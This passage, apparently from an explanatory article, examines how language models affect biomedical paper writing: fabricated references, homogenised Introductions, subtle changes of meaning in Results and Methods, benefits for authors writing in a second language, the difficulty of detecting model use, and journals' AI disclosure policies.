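Kobak worries that model use in Introductions could distort the prevailing view of a field. 王 quotes him as saying that any bias in the models would spread through the whole literature. Authors' own biases differ and partly cancel out, but if thousands of authors use the same few models, a bias those models share would not cancel out.

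Fabricated references are the best-documented error. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, published as a letter in *The Lancet*. They counted papers that cite at least one nonexistent paper, and used AI to distinguish fabrications from formatting differences.

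| Papers from | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The rate rose about tenfold, most sharply in mid-2024, but it is still low compared with the amount of model use. The preprint estimates that authors used a model on 77% of papers. If that is right, and every fabricated reference in 2025 came from a paper written with a model's help, about one such paper in 350 contained a fabricated reference. Most authors who use a model evidently check their references or never ask it for any.

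The audit doesn't show which sections the references were in, though Introductions and Discussions are the most likely places because they cite the most earlier work. It also covers only references to papers that don't exist. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that models misattribute statements as well. This kind of audit would miss a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain, and a reader would have to open the paper to notice the error.

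A model can also change the argument of an Introduction. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write new introductions for 76 published linguistics papers. For each paper, the models received the rest of the text and details of the works cited in the original introduction. Each model wrote one version with a basic prompt and another with a guide to how introductions are organised. The team then labelled the steps of the argument in all 608 generated introductions and the 76 originals.

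The scheme has ten steps, such as claiming that the topic is important, reviewing earlier research and pointing out a gap in it. Human authors used 5.3 of them on average, while the averages for the models ranged from 6.1 to 7.4. Authors often left out a standard element. For example, 32 of the 76 did not explicitly state a gap, and ten never claimed that the topic was important. The models added such missing elements in 86% to 96% of their versions.

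A model that always adds a sentence about what the article contributes could help some authors, such as the Spanish professor who ran into trouble because he had left this out. But saying that there is a gap in the research is also a factual claim. If a model adds "no trial has yet compared tarvexin with placebo" because introductions usually contain a sentence like that, the author has to search the literature to find out whether it is true.

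The generated introductions were also more alike. Nearly a third of the human-written introductions began directly with earlier research, compared with at most 12% in any set from the models. The guide made the models' introductions even more uniform, although it allowed the steps in any order. Sadallah and colleagues studied one field and had models draft whole introductions, so editing probably has a smaller effect. Biomedical introductions, which are short and already fairly standard, may also have less variety to lose.

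### Wrong details in Results and Methods

According to 王, Kobak is concerned about model use in Results sections because models can invent data. The risk depends on what the author asks the model to do. A model that drafts a paragraph from a table can misread a row or add a number that isn't in the table. When it edits a finished paragraph, the right numbers are already in the text, but it can still change their meaning.

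Suppose the tarvexin team writes, "Sleep quality did not differ significantly between the groups." A model might change this to the shorter, more readable "Sleep quality was similar in both groups." The new sentence rules out a large difference, but the original doesn't, because a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance if the trial is small.

A careful reader could find this error if the paper also gives the confidence interval. In Methods, the reader often has nothing to compare the text with. If an edit drops "independently" from "two authors independently assessed each scan", the paper describes a weaker procedure than the team used, and readers can't detect the mistake from the tables. Sometimes a trial registration or published protocol contains the missing detail, but many laboratory studies have neither.

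Errors in Methods sections are harder to count than fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues could check millions of references against databases of existing papers, but no database lists the dose that a laboratory gave its mice. An audit of Methods sections would need the authors' drafts or laboratory records, so a lack of known errors there is weak evidence that they are rare.

Models can also help authors find mistakes in these sections. The team behind one of the anaesthesia papers with a disclosure statement used AI to check that the numbers in the text matched the tables. A model used this way may leave no marker words, so the preprint's estimate for Results would miss one of the most useful things a model can do there.

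### Clearer English and fairer treatment

Language models help many authors describe good research in English that reviewers can follow, and a chatbot costs little or nothing, while a professional editor charges for every paper. Holzwarth and colleagues call the models a powerful tool for increasing equity, and Kobak is not surprised that people writing in a second language use them more.

The preprint reports the share of full papers with at least one of the 251 marker words, which is a rough measure of how far the vocabulary gap has closed.

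| Country of first author | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority native English speakers | 92% | 96% |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% |
| South Korea | 72% | 96% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% |

The gap between the two groups of countries shrank from 13 percentage points to one. This measures vocabulary, not clarity, and a paper that uses "invaluable" can still be hard to follow. But a reviewer who thinks less of a paper because of its English now has fewer differences in vocabulary to notice.

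Holzwarth and colleagues cite an argument that faster writing leaves researchers more time for research. It also lets researchers submit more papers, which gives reviewers more work. Holzwarth and colleagues worry that widespread use of models could make reasoning more uniform as well as language, which would fit the results for linguistics introductions.

Help from a model is probably most useful in the Discussion, where writing in English added the most difficulty for researchers in the Spanish survey. A rule that kept models out of Discussions to prevent overstatement would therefore most disadvantage authors who write in a second language. But these authors may find it harder to notice when a model has changed a claim. Someone who isn't sure how "may help" differs from "is likely to help" can't easily check whether an edit overstates the claim.

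### Writing as part of thinking

Some of the researchers' concerns would remain even if models made no mistakes. 王 reports Holzwarth's view that working through ideas and putting them into words is essential to research, and that authors who rely entirely on a model give this up. The preprint adds that authors who only proofread a model's text may reflect less and overlook weak arguments.

Researchers who have a model word their Discussion could miss problems they would have noticed while writing it. Suppose a member of the tarvexin team is looking for the right words to say that the drug worked especially well in people who sleep badly. She may realise that these patients had more migraine days at the start, and so more room to improve. A colleague who instead gives a model the notes "poor sleepers, improved, promising" gets a fluent sentence and may never think of this explanation.

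Writing the Methods section can also reveal decisions that a team hasn't made. For example, an author who can't explain how the team handled missing headache diaries may find that nobody decided. But the team has usually made most of its choices about methods by then, while it may still be working out what the results mean. The team therefore probably misses out on more thinking when a model writes the Discussion than when it writes the Methods.

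Light corrections generally leave the author's reasoning in place, because someone who writes a complete draft and then asks for better English has already done the thinking. Surveys suggest that more authors edit with a model than draft with one. But heavy edits can change what a paper claims, for example by replacing a new finding with one that merely "underscores" something, and authors who start from notes may not have done all the thinking before the model produces a draft.

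Authors could also do the thinking afterwards, by questioning every sentence a model has drafted. The keystroke study gives some reason to doubt that they would, since experienced participants restructured an abstract less when they knew a model had written it, though the abstract described research that wasn't their own.

### Why traces are a poor test of quality

Andrew Gray observes that everything that has been through a model looks similar. According to 王, he thinks this makes it hard for journals to filter out poor generated papers without also catching papers that a model only polished.

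Widespread model use makes the problem worse. Suppose two of every 100 submitted papers have no real research behind them, and 89 of the 100, including those two, show traces of a model. A journal that rejected every paper with traces would turn away 87 honest papers to stop those two.

Gray's point is strongest for marker words. The experiments with edited abstracts found that detectors flag drafted text much more often than lightly edited text. The structure of the argument may be another clue. When Sadallah and colleagues gave a reader a summary of the models' habits, the reader correctly classified 108 of 120 introductions as human or generated, relying almost entirely on structure. But even a perfect test for drafting would not measure quality, because a model can draft a sound Discussion from a researcher's careful notes and people have written many bad ones without a model.

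Siler regards the spread of language models as irreversible and wants future studies to examine how researchers use them as well as who uses them. Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, doesn't see the 89% as a scandal either, and is more concerned that researchers adopted the tools so quickly without any training.

### What journals ask authors to disclose

Journals therefore depend on authors to say what a model did. Many medical journals follow the ICMJE recommendations, which include *Use of AI by Authors* and *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*. The table compares these with the rules of three publishers. Elsevier's are in *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in August 2026, and Springer Nature's are in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*. The JAMA Network also revised its rules in August 2026, and RheumNow's *Updated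 Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises them.

| Rules | Must authors declare grammar correction? | Must they declare rewriting or drafting? | What they have to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Yes | Yes | How they used the tool |
| Elsevier | No | Yes, if the changes are substantive | Tool, purpose and extent of oversight |
| Springer Nature | Yes, as AI-assisted copy editing | Yes | Details of the use in preparing the manuscript |
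| JAMA Network | No | Yes | Tool, version, dates, and how and where they used it |

All four depend mainly on what the model did, not on which section it worked on. ICMJE regards grammar correction as generally acceptable but asks editors to consider generated content in the context of the work. It also warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Elsevier's threshold is "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization", and it considers generating whole sections inappropriate without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author.

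Correcting is hard to distinguish from rewriting, and Matsubara (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that the criteria for disclosure remain unclear. The edit that produced "These findings underscore the potential of tarvexin" replaced most of the original sentence, so Elsevier would presumably want a declaration, but the author had only asked for better English. Under an older version of Springer Nature's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, authors didn't need to declare such AI-assisted copy editing, but under the newer version they do.

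Elsevier also requires authors to disclose translation by AI, and asks that someone who knows both languages and the science check the result. This check is sensible for a Discussion full of careful qualifications, but an author who needs the translation because of weak English will have to find someone else to do it.

Springer Nature comes closest to treating interpretation separately. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) gives an "amber" rating, which advises caution, to AI use that may influence interpretation, framing or emphasis. Examples include extensive copy editing and comparing results with the existing literature, and authors must be able to demonstrate human judgement. A Discussion mainly compares results with the literature, but the amber rating also applies when a model suggests an experimental method.

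The JAMA Network's strictest rules on AI use depend on the type of content. According to RheumNow, authors may not use AI to generate references or to draft opinion articles and letters, because the journals want human insight in those formats. Authors may still use it, with disclosure, on the Discussion of a research paper, much of which is also opinion.

Some journals ask authors where in a paper they used AI. The JAMA Network asks "how and where", and PLOS required authors to specify which parts AI affected, according to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*. PLOS has since revised its rules, as *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) announced on 2 December.

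The section estimates are a good reason to ask authors which sections a model worded. If authors use a model on 89% of papers, readers learn little from a statement that they used one. They would learn more from a statement about each section, especially Methods, where the estimate for complete sections is 54% and a guess would be wrong almost half the time. It would also help to know whether the model corrected, rewrote or drafted the text. Authors could write "Corrected the English throughout and drafted the limitations paragraph" in one line, and an editor would know which paragraph to read more carefully.

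*Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* found rules on AI at 29 of the 32 orthopaedic and general biomedical journals it examined. Of these, 28 required authors to disclose AI use, and 11 recommended doing so in the Methods section. Readers could easily think a disclosure there describes how the authors did the research, even if the model mostly worked on the Discussion. Elsevier avoids this by reserving Methods for AI used in the research itself and asking for a separate declaration about the writing.

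More detailed forms won't help if authors leave them blank, and so far few disclose anything. Matsubara suggests that some fear a well-written manuscript will get a lower score if it comes with an AI statement. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now require a statement in every paper they publish. If every paper has one, a statement no longer makes an author stand out. The editors also write in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) that there should be no "penalty" for using AI.

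Editors can't check these statements by counting marker words, but they can ask for records. Elsevier advises authors to keep their prompts, the model's output and evidence of their own revisions, such as tracked changes, and to provide documentation if an editor asks. If a claim in a Discussion is disputed, the most useful record would be the last draft before the model worked on the text, because it would show whether the author had used "may" in the claim.
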